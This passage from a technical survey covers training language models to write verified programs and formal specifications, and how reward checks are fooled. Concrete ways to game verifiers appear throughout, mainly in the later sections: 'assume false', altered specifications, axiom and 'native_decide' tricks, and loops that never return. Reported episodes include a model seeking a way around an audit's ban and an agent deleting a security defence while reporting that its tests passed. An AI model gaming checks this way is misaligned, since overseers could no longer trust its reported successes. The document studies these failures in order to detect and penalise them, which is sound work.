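| Model size | Tests rejected, supervised training only | Tests rejected, comparison reward | Tests rejected, negative-test reward | Verified, negative-test reward |
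|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.7 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 3.6 |
| 1.5B | 17.8 | 19.5 | 22.2 | 4.4 |
| 3B | 17.1 | 17.8 | 22.7 | 8.0 |
| 7B | 18.2 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 10.4 |

Negative tests gave the best result at every model size, but the absolute numbers are low. Even the largest model's specifications accepted three quarters of the wrong outputs, and nine in ten of its attempts failed to verify. Before reinforcement learning, about 5.4% of its attempts had verified.

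The rejection figures exceed the verified rates because they also count specifications that Dafny did not accept. A false specification can easily reject tests, and `ensures false` rejects all of them. The reward therefore needs both verification and test rejection. When the researchers removed the verification stage from the reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer of its programs passed verification than before reinforcement learning.

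Negative tests also limit which programs can serve as training data, because the method must always give the same output for the same input and a computer must be able to evaluate the specification. Only 4,663 of 15,906 verified programs translated from Python reached the final dataset, mainly because the script could not build self-contained tests for many files.

### When the program itself is wrong

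Unlike *Re:Form*, *SpecRL* does not need a reference specification, but both need a program that is already correct, because a specification that perfectly describes a buggy program will also describe the bug.

Negative tests can reward an incorrect specification when the code has a bug. For example, the method mentioned earlier starts its running maximum at zero, so it returns 0 on [−5, −2], and the script records 0 as the real output. If the language model then proposes −2 as a wrong output, training rewards a specification for rejecting the right answer.

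A verifier reward has a similar effect. *Re:Form* tested its trained model on six small programs with bugs or hidden assumptions. One was an absolute-value function that returned negative numbers unchanged. The model wrote `ensures y >= 0`, which is what the function's name implies, and Dafny rejected the program. That rejection would help a programmer find the bug. In training, however, the model would get no verification reward for this specification, but would get one for a specification that matched the faulty code.

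### Starting from the description

A model that writes a specification from an English description does not depend on an existing program being correct, and the task is closer to what a programmer needs. On the benchmark of Python issues from *SWE-Proof* (2026), described earlier, agents that wrote their own specifications before fixing an issue succeeded at most 85.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% without specifications. Agents given a correct specification did substantially better.

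Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters to write Lean specifications from a problem's description, its input limits and some test cases. Checking a Lean specification on a test case can require a proof, because a condition such as "no shorter path exists" covers every possible path and Lean can't try them all. The model therefore writes each postcondition twice, once as a plain statement of the condition and once as a function that returns yes or no. A script runs the function on the tests, and the function must accept the outputs of a reference solution and reject altered ones.

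The two versions could disagree, so each file also contains a theorem stating that they agree on all valid inputs. Training leaves the theorem unproved to save time. Wang and colleagues later tried to prove it for one accepted output per problem and succeeded for 99.2% of these outputs with both models.

An attempt that passes every check earns 1. Otherwise its reward depends on the first check it fails:

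| First failure | Reward |
|---|---|
| Output is malformed, or special-cases the test inputs | 0 |
| Does not compile | 0.1 |
| Gives a wrong result on a test | 0.2 |
| Alters the given tests | 0.1 |
| Restates an algorithm instead of a condition | 0.1 |
| Fails a language model's review of its overall quality | 0.4 |

When a specification restates an algorithm, a proof against it shows only that two programs agree, and both may contain the same mistake. Such a specification may still accept only right answers. About 8% of the specification attempts in training failed because they restated an algorithm. Wang and colleagues gave these attempts a reward of 0.1, which they chose by recomputing the advantages from their training logs with different reward values. At 0.3, these attempts would have had a positive advantage in groups where no attempt fully succeeded, so GRPO would have reinforced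 them. At 0.1, their average advantage was negative in every group.

Other shortcuts were less common. A model could write a test that is always true, alter an expected output, or define the precondition to exclude an awkward test input. The script caught the larger model special-casing tests, supplying too few real ones, or altering them in 1.7% of its attempts, but it may have missed other cases.

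The larger model's success rate on a single attempt at a new problem was 4.5% before training, 18.7% after supervised training and 65.7% after reinforcement learning. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5, reached 57.7%. These scores use the same kinds of tests and language-model judges that supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from learning what the judges accept. The result on Verina is better evidence because its score depends on a reference specification written by experts. With test cases in the prompt, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's success rate there from 57.3% to 91.9%.

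Two of the researchers also read 100 accepted specifications and found errors in 10, all in the precondition. The judges' questions about specifications mainly concern the postcondition, which may explain why the judges missed these errors.

This method needs a correct solution to each training problem to label the tests, and language models to judge what the tests miss. Supervised training on worked examples is an alternative to reinforcement learning. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) trained models on 343,000 examples taken from records of a system repairing its own specifications, which improved the base models' results by 62% to 106%. On Verina without test cases in the prompt, the best of these models succeeded on 47.6% of single attempts, compared with 84.5% for Wang and colleagues' larger model, which started from a different base model.

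Tests like these can also judge a specification outside training, as Agarwal and colleagues do for Verus.

### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, a model learns from problems that it or a companion model invents. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to Verus with a 3-billion-parameter model. A proposer writes a function's specification without any code. A solver then makes ten attempts at a program and proof, Verus checks them, and the solver trains on one accepted solution per problem. The proposer then writes new specifications, and the cycle repeats.

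Wilf and colleagues chose this method over GRPO so that training would not penalize correct programs that Verus rejects.

If the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver succeeded, it could collect that reward by proposing trivial specifications such as `ensures true`. Wilf and colleagues avoid this by giving the proposer no reward and keeping its weights fixed. It adapts only through its prompt, which contains twelve earlier specifications labelled by the solver's success rate on them. A specification counts as easy if at least 80% of attempts verify, medium if 20% to 80% do, hard if some but fewer than 20% do, and impossible if none do. Each prompt asks for a problem at one of these four levels, and each level gets an equal share of the requests.

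The difficulty labels control difficulty only loosely. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard, with a wide spread in both groups. Removing the labels lowered the average score across three benchmarks from 43.3% to 40.9%. Using the same examples in every prompt lowered it to 38.7%, mainly because the proposer then repeated itself more. Removing the verifier, so that the solver trained on all its attempts, lowered it to 27.9%.

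The procedure does not measure whether a proposed specification is strong. A script removes duplicates and checks each specification by attaching it to a dummy program body that Verus does not verify. This catches syntax and type errors, which affected about half of the distinct proposals. It would not catch `ensures true` or a contradictory precondition, either of which the solver could satisfy immediately. A contradictory postcondition would also pass but do little harm, because no solution would verify and enter the training data.

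The proposals cannot have been mostly trivial, because the solver improved on problems from other sources. After training on proposals developed from 274 specifications translated from Dafny, it solved 25.3% of MBPP tasks in Verus on a single attempt, compared with 11.0% for the same model trained only on the original 274. On HumanEval, the rates were 16.2% and 11.0%.

Self-play also tolerates weak specifications better than the other methods do. The proposer's specifications aren't meant to describe a task someone had in mind, so they can't misstate one, and a weak specification is just an easy exercise. The method starts from a set of specifications that came from problems people wrote. The solver gets practice at proving, but not at turning a person's request into a specification.

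## Testing a specification against the intention behind it

When a model or a person turns a request into a formal specification, someone has to judge whether the two match. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can settle this, because nothing else records what the user wanted. Every automatic check therefore compares the specification with a substitute, such as test cases, the program or a written description. The check can miss any error that the specification shares with the substitute.

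### Running the specification on known answers

Agarwal and colleagues test a specification on input-output pairs whose correct verdict is already known, as *SpecRL* does, but they use the results to grade agents that write Verus specifications from English. Their benchmark has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. For each task the agent writes a precondition and a postcondition, but no program.

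Contest problems come with valid inputs and correct outputs, which test only whether a specification accepts what it should. The tests of whether it rejects what it should come from hacks, which are inputs that Codeforces competitors propose to break each other's solutions after those solutions have passed the official tests. If Codeforces rejects a hack as invalid, it becomes a test of the precondition. If the hack is valid and the attacked program answers it wrongly, the wrong answer becomes a test of the postcondition. These wrong outputs come from programs that people believed were correct, rather than from a language model. On average, a task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs, so the tests can expose all four kinds of flaw in the binary-search example above.

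To handle "for all" conditions, the grading script first has Verus try to prove either that the specification accepts the test case or that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the script replaces each "for all" with a loop over a limited range, compiles the specification into Rust, and runs it. This restricts what an agent can write, but not severely, since on at least 86% of the tasks some model wrote a specification that passed every test.

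Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per task, and could check its drafts against three sample tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models succeeded on 21.5% to 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Newer models would probably do better.

Success fell as the problems got harder. Gemini passed 90% of the easiest group and 50% of the hardest, though the hardest group is small. But many failures had little to do with solving the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks where each input had one right answer and GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. For 153 of them, the same model wrote Python code that passed the tests.

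Some of the faulty specifications were too loose, and at least one was too strict. One task was to split a range of integers into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows the pair (3, 6). Another task was to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the lowest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area, and the same model left out the requirement that the ratio be the lowest. On a third task, Gemini wrote a complicated condition that rejected right answers.

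In a fourth case, both models left out the guarantee that all but at most one of the input rectangles share a common point. This omission would not make the verifier accept a wrong program, but it would probably prevent a correct one from being verified, because the proof needs the guarantee.

Without tests that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%. A language model is a poor replacement for these tests. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test.

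Tests also catch errors that people miss. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but it required only that every element of the result occur in both lists, with no repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Automatic tests with altered outputs exposed the flaw.

This method has the same limit as program testing. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a few dozen tests of each kind catch nearly all the failures that their full test suite catches. That suggests more tests of the same kind would add little, but the estimate doesn't cover errors that the full suite misses.

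### Proving that the program and specification match

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, use a proof instead of tests. Their check takes a program and a specification and tries to prove that each determines the other. For every input $x$ and output $y$, Dafny must prove both

$$\mathrm{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x, P(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Pre}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Post}(x, y) \Rightarrow y = P(x).$$

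The left-hand formula is ordinary verification. The right-hand one requires that the program's output be the only one the specification allows.

Suppose a method returns the larger of two integers, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least as large as the first integer. A script picks an arbitrary value that meets this postcondition, calls the method, and has Dafny try to prove that the value equals the method's result. For the inputs 3 and 5, the arbitrary value could be 4, so the proof fails. Dafny uses only a method's postconditions when it verifies a call, so the proof can succeed only if they allow a single output. Silva and colleagues look for a counterexample to the same property by searching for two verified programs with different outputs.

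A pass proves that the specification determines a unique output. A failure may mean that the specification is too weak, that the task has several right answers, or that Dafny did not find the proof. The pass rate was 76.2% for programs in Dafny-Synthesis, 61.3% in CloverBench and 43.1% in DafnyBench. Each CloverBench specification had already been checked by hand to confirm that it determines a unique output, so some of the failures there are probably due to Dafny not finding a proof.

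The example Zeng and colleagues give of a weak expert specification is also doubtful. The specification is for a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array, and they repair it by requiring that the array's length not change. A Dafny array has a fixed length, so every program already meets this requirement. The failure more likely came from how the check compared the two arrays.

The score is very hard to earn on new problems. Zeng and colleagues tested three general-purpose models from 2025 on algorithmic problems written by a language model, with four attempts per problem. The models had to write both the program and its specification. GPT-5 did best, with a matching pair on 2.65% of problems, and many of those pairs solved a simpler problem than the one in the prompt.

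This is because neither formula contains the intention $I$. In the cowbell task from Tan's training run, the program `result := 0` met the postcondition `result >= 0`. That pair would fail the equivalence check, since 5 also meets the postcondition but the program never returns it. If the model may write the specification too, it can change the postcondition to `result == 0`, and the pair then passes although the program is still wrong. Any program that always ends and gives one output per input passes with a specification that says the output equals whatever the program returns. A model rewarded for equivalence alone would therefore do best by writing trivial programs, because they are the easiest to describe exactly.

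The check is more useful when the task supplies the specification. It would have flagged `result >= 0` before training started, without anyone working out the right answer. Somebody would still have to review the specifications it flags, because some tasks have several right answers.

### Comparing code, specification and description

Zeng and colleagues add a comparison with the English request, an idea they take from *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023). Clover takes a program, its specification and an English description, and accepts them only if every pair agrees in both directions, which makes six checks. Dafny performs one of them by verifying the program against the specification.

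The other five work by reconstruction. GPT-4 receives one of the three items and writes another from it, which is then compared with the original. A script compares two programs by running them on five inputs, and two specifications by checking whether Dafny can prove them equivalent. GPT-4 compares two descriptions. For the cowbell task, GPT-4 would probably write a stronger specification from the description, and Dafny could not prove it equivalent to `result >= 0`.

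Sun and colleagues tested this on 60 textbook programs and 240 wrong variants, all of which Dafny accepted. The six checks together rejected every wrong variant. They accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when each check had one try, and 52 when each had ten. Given these results, the true rate of accepting wrong variants like these is probably below about 1.3%. Training a model against the checks would be a harsher test, because the model would be rewarded for finding wrong examples that pass.

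Most of the protection came from rebuilding the specification from the description and using Dafny to compare it with the original. Even with ten tries, this check rejected every variant in which only the specification was too weak, but it rejected only half of those in which Sun and colleagues had weakened the description as well. The least reliable check rebuilt the description from the specification and used GPT-4 to compare it with the original. GPT-4 often overlooked missing information, and this check caught just 4 of the 60 variants in which both the description and the specification were weaker.

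Clover also found errors in human-written Dafny programs. It rejected nine of the 33 within its scope, and six of those nine were faulty. In five, the description contradicted the preconditions, and the sixth had a trivial postcondition.

Agreement between the code, specification and detailed description is still only evidence, because all three can contain the same misreading. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that occurs more than once. If a model writes the code, specification and detailed description from that one request, all three will probably follow the more common reading and agree. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming a precise description, and they left two programs out of their second test because the descriptions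 allowed several answers.

Later work has mostly improved the step from description to specification. Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER with the same check, using much better models.

### Proving that a description and its tests conflict

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) applies the same idea to a task's tests before any agent attempts the task. It looks for tasks in which no program can both follow the description and pass the tests, since an agent rewarded for passing can then succeed only by departing from the description. In one example, a corrupted test led an agent to delete a defence against session hijacking that the task had asked it to keep, and the agent reported that all tests passed.

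SpecGuard uses three language-model agents. One reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a Lean function. Another translates the tests into Lean. The third writes a connector that passes each test's inputs to the function. If the function's result differs from a test's expected result, Lean checks a proof of the disagreement. A completed proof shows that no program can satisfy both the Lean function and the translated tests. If Lean can't complete the proof, the tool can still report a conflict found by running the function, or return "inconclusive".

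Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a majority vote of five language-model judgments, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both.

| Result (%) | SpecGuard | Language-model vote |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0 (51.1 with a certificate) | 60.2 |
| Inconclusive | 34.9 | 0 |
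| Conflict missed | 8.1 | 39.8 |
| False alarm on unaltered tasks | 6.0 | 2.3 |

SpecGuard missed about a fifth as many conflicts as the vote, but only because it gave no answer on a third of the tasks, and it did not find more conflicts. Its advantage is the certificate, which anyone can recheck without trusting the model. With Claude Fable 5 in place of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found 72.8% of the conflicts.

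A certificate is only as reliable as the two translations it depends on. Biyani and Dvijotham read 60 certified cases and judged 52 of the translations faithful, two weak and six spurious. Of 99 wrong verdicts they traced to a cause, 69% came from the connector and none from Lean's proof checking. They also ran the tool on 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public projects, and it found nine, eight of them with certificates.

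SpecGuard finds tests that contradict the description, which is a different fault from tests or specifications that are too weak. A program that computes the right answer satisfies both the cowbell postcondition and its description, so a check for contradictions would find nothing wrong with the task.

### How often models weaken a specification

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models weaken a specification when they are not rewarded for doing so. VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages that also tracks which parts of memory a function may use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each received 303 C functions in three forms and had to add whatever VeriFast needed for a proof. In one form, an English comment described the function's behaviour. In the other two, the preconditions and postconditions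 were already formal, and the model could change them.

At least two researchers compared each of the 2,727 results with the original. They judged the preconditions and postconditions equivalent in 87% of cases, stronger in 5%, weaker in 4% and otherwise changed in 3%. Of the 116 weaker cases, 114 came from English descriptions, about one in eight of the functions described that way. The other two were among the 1,818 functions that came with formal conditions.

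The models made one attempt and saw no messages from the verifier, so these are probably mistakes rather than attempts to get past it. The figure for English is also uncertain, because the researchers often disagreed about what the comments meant and their overall agreement was only fair by the usual statistical standard. Still, the models rarely weakened a formal specification they already had, which supports freezing the specification during training, as Ma and colleagues and Tan do. The result also suggests that translating from English will produce some weak specifications even if nobody is trying to cheat.

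### The cost of writing and reviewing specifications

All these checks still require a person to do some reading, and a full specification can be as hard to write and review as the program itself. The Codeforces results support the point about writing, since a model often wrote correct code for a problem it could not specify. Reviewing is also hard. Zeng and colleagues tried to repair 14 expert-written specifications that had failed their check and succeeded with eight.

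A specification is often much shorter than the program and its proof, and it needs only one review, however many programs a model writes for it. In Tan's first run, one reading of each specification would have covered more than 200 programs. A reviewer can also skip the proof annotations, because the verifier checks those. The verified programs in the VeriFast study average 43 lines of code and 81 lines of what Fan and colleagues call specifications, but the 81 lines include the annotations.

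How much shorter depends on the software. Ma and colleagues report a median specification of 16 lines on DafnyBench, with one precondition and two postconditions. On SWE-Proof, whose tasks come from real Python projects, the median is 117 lines, with four preconditions and eight postconditions. Most of those lines are presumably definitions that the conditions use. A reviewer has to read these too, because a mistake in a definition changes the meaning of every condition that uses it. Reviewing a specification once also helps less on SWE-Proof, because each issue has its own specification, and a team that worked this way would have to read a new one for every change.

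A specification can be short because it leaves something out. Fan and colleagues' introductory example is a C function that adds a value to the end of a linked list. Its precondition and postcondition are one line each and require only that the list contain no cycles before and after the call. A function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy them. To rule that out, the specification must also require that the new value come last and that the old values keep their order.

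Lahiri suggests ways to reduce how much people have to read. One condition that every operation on a data structure must preserve can replace many conditions on separate functions. For some narrow kinds of software, a tool can generate the program from the specification. Lahiri and other researchers have produced verified parsers for 20 network formats this way. People then have to review only the specification, although it must describe the format completely.

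### Why none of these checks is a proof

A proof connects one formal statement to another. Dafny can prove that a program meets a specification or that two specifications are equivalent, and Lean can prove that a formal description contradicts a formal test. To prove that a specification captures an intention, a tool would need the intention stated formally. That statement would be another specification, and it would be just as uncertain whether it was right.

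Test cases come closest to capturing the intention behind a specification, because each one records a judgment about a particular input and output. A single reliable test case can show that a specification is wrong, but passing any finite number of them doesn't show that it is right. The formula for a program's chance of passing random tests also applies to specifications.

Users sometimes haven't decided exactly what they want until they are asked. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, generates several programs from a request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and prompts the user to say which results are right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, the user might have to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no has decided that repeats don't count, which the request left open. In a study with 15 professional developers on short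 problems, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with the tool.

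## Altered specifications, unproved assumptions and admitted axioms

A careful specification protects the reward only if the verifier checks the model's program against it. A model that writes the whole file can avoid that check by changing the specification (for example, by adding `requires false`) or by using a construct that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof.

In the linear search shown earlier, a model can leave all three postconditions alone and put an escape hatch in the body:

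```
method Search(arr: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= arr.Length
  ensures pos < arr.Length ==> arr[pos] == key
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> arr[j] != key
{
  assume false;
}
```

Dafny has to prove the postconditions for every execution that reaches the end of the method. No execution continues past a false assumption, so Dafny has nothing left to prove and the method verifies.

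Some changes to the specification are harder to notice than an added `requires false`. If a sorting task has the postcondition `ensures Sorted(b)`, a model can keep that line and replace the definition of `Sorted` with one that is always true.

### What escape hatches are for

Besides standing in for unfinished proofs, escape hatches can describe code that the tool cannot analyse. The table lists the main ones.

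| Tool | Construct | What the checker accepts without proof | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume` | The stated condition, from that point on | Finding out which fact a stuck proof needs |
| Dafny | `{:axiom}` on a lemma | The lemma | Stating a fact that someone proved elsewhere |
| Dafny | `{:extern}` | The contract of code in another language | Calling a library |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | Everything in the method | Skipping a slow proof while working on another |
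| Verus | `assume`, `admit` | One condition, or all that remains | Placeholders |
| Verus | `external_body` | A function's contract, whatever its body does | Wrapping code that Verus cannot analyse |
| Lean | `sorry` | Whatever is left to prove | Placeholders |
| Lean | `axiom` | The stated claim | Adding a principle to the logic |
| Lean | `native_decide` | The result of running compiled code | Computations too long for the kernel |
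| Rocq | `Admitted`, `admit` | An unfinished theorem or goal | Placeholders |
| Rocq | `Axiom`, `Parameter` | The stated claim | Classical logic, abstract interfaces |
| Rocq | `Unset Guard Checking` | That a recursive function ends | Experimenting with definitions that the check rejects |

An honest escape hatch can still be wrong. When a Dafny program calls a C# library, someone has to write the library's contract by hand, and a page from the Dafny project's wiki, *Modeling External State Correctly*, warns that a false contract can make the whole proof worthless. For example:

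```
class {:extern} Counter {
  ghost var total: int
  method {:extern} Add(n: int)
    ensures total == old(total) + n
}
```

The author forgot the line `modifies this`, which would let `Add` change the counter. Dafny therefore treats `total` as unchanged by the call, while the contract specifies that it grows by `n`. These two statements contradict each other after a call to `Add(1)`, so Dafny can prove any claim that follows. A model could exploit this contract without writing an escape hatch of its own.

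### Programs that never return

A postcondition describes the state of the program when a method returns. A method that never returns cannot violate it, so Dafny accepts this one, which promises a number both above and below zero:

```
method Impossible() returns (r: int)
  ensures r > 0 && r < 0
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

This weaker guarantee, that the output is right if the program returns, is called partial correctness. Total correctness also guarantees that the program returns. The formula given earlier for a verified program uses the program's output $P(x)$, so it presupposes that the program returns.

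The clause `decreases *` switches off the termination check. Without it, Dafny requires every loop and recursive call to make some quantity shrink, as in the linear search. A loop can have the clause only if the method containing it does too, and any method that calls that method must also have it. A model therefore can't add the clause to a loop without also adding it to the method's header, where a check that compares headers will find it.

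Dafny allows no such exception in proofs, because a lemma that called itself forever could prove anything:

```
lemma Anything()
  ensures false
{
  Anything();
}
```

Each call relies on the next one's promise. Dafny rejects the lemma because nothing shrinks between calls.

Current versions of Verus also check that executable loops end, unless the programmer turns the check off with an attribute. Nagini checks termination only where the specification requires it, so a program that runs forever could earn full reward on a task without that requirement.

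Lean and Rocq need functions to terminate for their logic to be sound, since a function that ran forever could be used to prove a false statement. Lean lets a programmer mark a function `partial`, but then hides its definition from the kernel, so almost nothing can be proved about what it returns. In Rocq, people usually model a program that might not terminate by limiting its number of steps.

### Computation as proof in Lean

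Lean can prove some statements by calculation. The tactic `decide` finds a procedure that decides whether the statement is true, and the kernel evaluates it step by step, which is slow for large cases. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the procedure to machine code instead. According to Lean's programming documentation, it runs the code, checks that the answer is "true" and adds an axiom stating that answer.

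The proof then depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. It also depends on every library function for which someone has supplied a faster replacement, because compiled code uses the replacement and the kernel uses the original. The two can disagree:

```
def alwaysYes (n : Nat) : Bool := true

@[implemented_by alwaysYes]
def isEven (n : Nat) : Bool := n % 2 == 0

theorem wrong : isEven 3 = true := by native_decide
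theorem right : isEven 3 = false := by decide
```

Lean accepts both theorems, which together prove that true equals false. In *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025), the Lean contributor Mario Carneiro objected that accepting such proofs meant trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that faulty replacements and compiler bugs have both led to proofs of a contradiction, and they advise anyone scoring a prover to ban or restrict `native_decide`.

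Many uses of compiled code in proofs are harmless. The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers, uses it to check a certificate from an outside solver. In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), GasStationManager, a pseudonymous member of the Lean community's chat site, found `native_decide` in 11 of Kimina-Prover's published solutions to miniF2F problems. The one discussed in detail used it only to count the members of a small set.

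In 2026, Lean changed how it records proofs that use `native_decide`. According to *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026), the list of axioms behind such a proof used to contain two general entries, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. Now each computation adds its own axiom, with `_native` in the name. A reward script that rejects proofs by looking for the two old names would stop detecting `native_decide` after an upgrade. A script that accepts only a fixed list of standard axioms would keep working.

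### Auditing each submission

Ma and colleagues run an integrity audit on every submission, and its verdict overrides the verifier's. It has two parts.

The first part of the script checks the specification. For each task, the script stores the header of every routine, including its preconditions, postconditions and termination measures, along with the types these mention. It extracts the same items from the submitted file and compares the parsed clauses, so a model can reformat the file, rename a local variable or reorder independent clauses. The check fails if the model drops, adds, weakens or strengthens a clause. The model may also add assertions inside a method, because they are part of the proof.

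The stored items do not include the bodies of functions that a specification uses, such as `Sorted`. This is no problem in annotation repair, where a further check requires the program's code to stay unchanged. Whether it is a problem in code generation is less clear, because Ma and colleagues say in one place that they remove the bodies of methods, constructors and lemmas from these tasks, and in another that they remove function bodies too. If they remove function bodies, the model sometimes writes the definitions that determine what its specification means.

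The second part looks for escape hatches: assumptions, claims stated without a proof (axioms, admitted lemmas and external bodies), and directives that exclude code from verification. The script first removes comments and text strings, where the word `assume` is harmless. It then compares the submission with the file that the task supplied and rejects only the escape hatches that the model added.

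The audit has to allow the author's escape hatches, because SWE-Proof's reference programs contain 0.5 declared axioms on average. It would therefore not flag a model that exploited a faulty one, like the counter's contract above.

### How the penalties order the outcomes

The graded reward described earlier gives a submission an obligation ratio $\Omega$ between 0 and 1, plus 2 if the whole program verifies. The audit withholds the 2 and subtracts a penalty:

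$$s = \Omega - 1\cdot[\text{specification altered}] - 3\cdot[\text{escape hatch added}] + 2\cdot[\text{verified and audit passed}].$$

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Escape hatch added | −2 or lower |

Without the audit, a program with an altered specification could score 3. The audit limits its score to at most 0, so a model always does at least as well by submitting an honest attempt. The two scores are equal only when the program with the altered specification has every obligation proved and the honest attempt has none proved.

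The larger penalty can weaken the signal against altering the specification, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the spread. Suppose five of eight attempts are honest and score 0.5, two alter the specification and score 0, and one adds `assume false` and scores −2. The advantages are about +0.54, −0.08 and −2.55. The −2 lowers the mean and widens the spread so much that the update hardly discourages altering the specification. If the assumption had also scored 0, all three dishonest attempts would have had an advantage of about −1.29. The problem fades once the model stops adding escape hatches.

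### Two logged episodes

In one episode that Ma and colleagues print, the model had to repair the annotations of a method that removes the odd numbers from an array. It first rewrote a `for` loop as a `while` loop, which was not allowed, and scored 0. Its second attempt, a legitimate partial proof, scored 0.6.

The third submission was essentially an empty file. Dafny reported success because a file with no methods has no proof obligations. The audit found the specification missing, and the score was 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Without the audit, the submission would have received the verification bonus and scored 2.4. On the fourth attempt, the model restored the program, added the invariant it needed and scored 3.

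The specification in the other episode, from a file of exercises, is impossible to satisfy. It requires a method `q` to take whole numbers $x$ and $y$, more than 2 apart, and return a whole number $z$ whose square lies strictly between them, but no such $z$ exists for 4 and 8. The exercise uses this to show that another method can prove that 1 equals 2 by calling `q`.

The model noted in a comment that `q` was impossible and wrote `assume false` as the body. Dafny verified the file. The model had also left out one of the file's other methods, so it incurred both penalties and scored 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

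On its next turn the model considered whether the ban covered only the exact phrase `assume false`, and drafted this approach:

- a loop that increases $z$ from 0 until $z^2$ lies between $x$ and $y$
- after the loop, an `assume` stating that $z^2$ lies between them

The assumption is unnecessary because the loop's exit condition already gives the postcondition if the loop ends. For 4 and 8 it never ends, so without the termination check, Dafny would accept this loop as a solution to an impossible task. The draft included a termination measure, `y - x`, but Dafny would have rejected it because that quantity never changes. The model reached its length limit before submitting anything more, and the episode's reward stayed at −3.

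The model got its clue from the audit's message, which named the forbidden construct. Models can also run the audit at any time before submitting, which helps an honest model fix an accidental edit but also shows a dishonest one what the audit rejects. Ma and colleagues say this episode is why the penalty is much worse than the score for submitting nothing.

### What changed during training

At the start of the DafnyBench runs, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. The rate fell in every run, ending near zero for the 35-billion-parameter model. On SWE-Proof code generation, the failure rate ended at 0.4%. In two later runs, where the model also had to fix the real Python project, no submission added an escape hatch.

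The early failures probably overstate how often models tried to cheat, because changing a `for` loop to a `while` loop or forgetting to copy a method also counts as a failure. An untrained model has not yet been rewarded for cheating, and much of the decline in failures may come from the model learning to return the file intact.

The final figures have the opposite weakness, since the audit can count only what it detects. Ma and colleagues point out that the specification check compares a submission with a known right answer, whereas the search for escape hatches can find only the constructs on its list. If a model used a construct missing from the list, the audit would count its programs as genuine successes.

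### A simpler detector

Tan's reward script also guards against both kinds of cheating, but more simply. It compares the text of the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals, ignoring differences in spacing, and searches for constructs that bypass verification, including `assume false` and `{:verify false}`.

A search for those two phrases would miss `assume 1 == 2`, which has the same effect. It would also miss a model that declares its own false lemma and calls it:

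```
lemma {:axiom} Trust()
  ensures false
```

Tan measures cheating with a stricter definition of success, which also excludes "unconstrained" `assume` statements and changes to types and termination clauses. Neither this definition nor the looser one explicitly rules out redefining a predicate like `Sorted`.

In the first run, cheating scored 0, the same as a program that did not build, so training favored neither when a group contained only those two outcomes. A later penalty of −0.5 for cheating fixed this, but unlike Ma and colleagues' penalties, it was the same whether the model altered the specification or switched off the verifier.

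From the second run on, the model returned separate pieces of code, and a script inserted them into the original file. This protects the specification better than comparing it afterwards, because the model never has to copy it. The model can still use escape hatches, such as unproved assumptions, in the method bodies and helper definitions it writes.

### Asking the checker instead of searching the text

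A proof assistant can report what a finished proof depends on. In Lean the command is `#print axioms`:

```
theorem helper (n : Nat) : n < 100 := sorry
theorem target : 500 < 100 := helper 500

#print axioms target
-- 'target' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The proof of `target` contains no `sorry`, and Lean's editor marks it as proved. If `helper` were in an imported file, searching the submission for `sorry` would not reveal the problem. The command checks everything the proof depends on, so it finds the unfinished lemma. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend checking the command's output when computing a reward.

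| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Listed constructs in the submitted file | Unlisted constructs, and anything in imported files |
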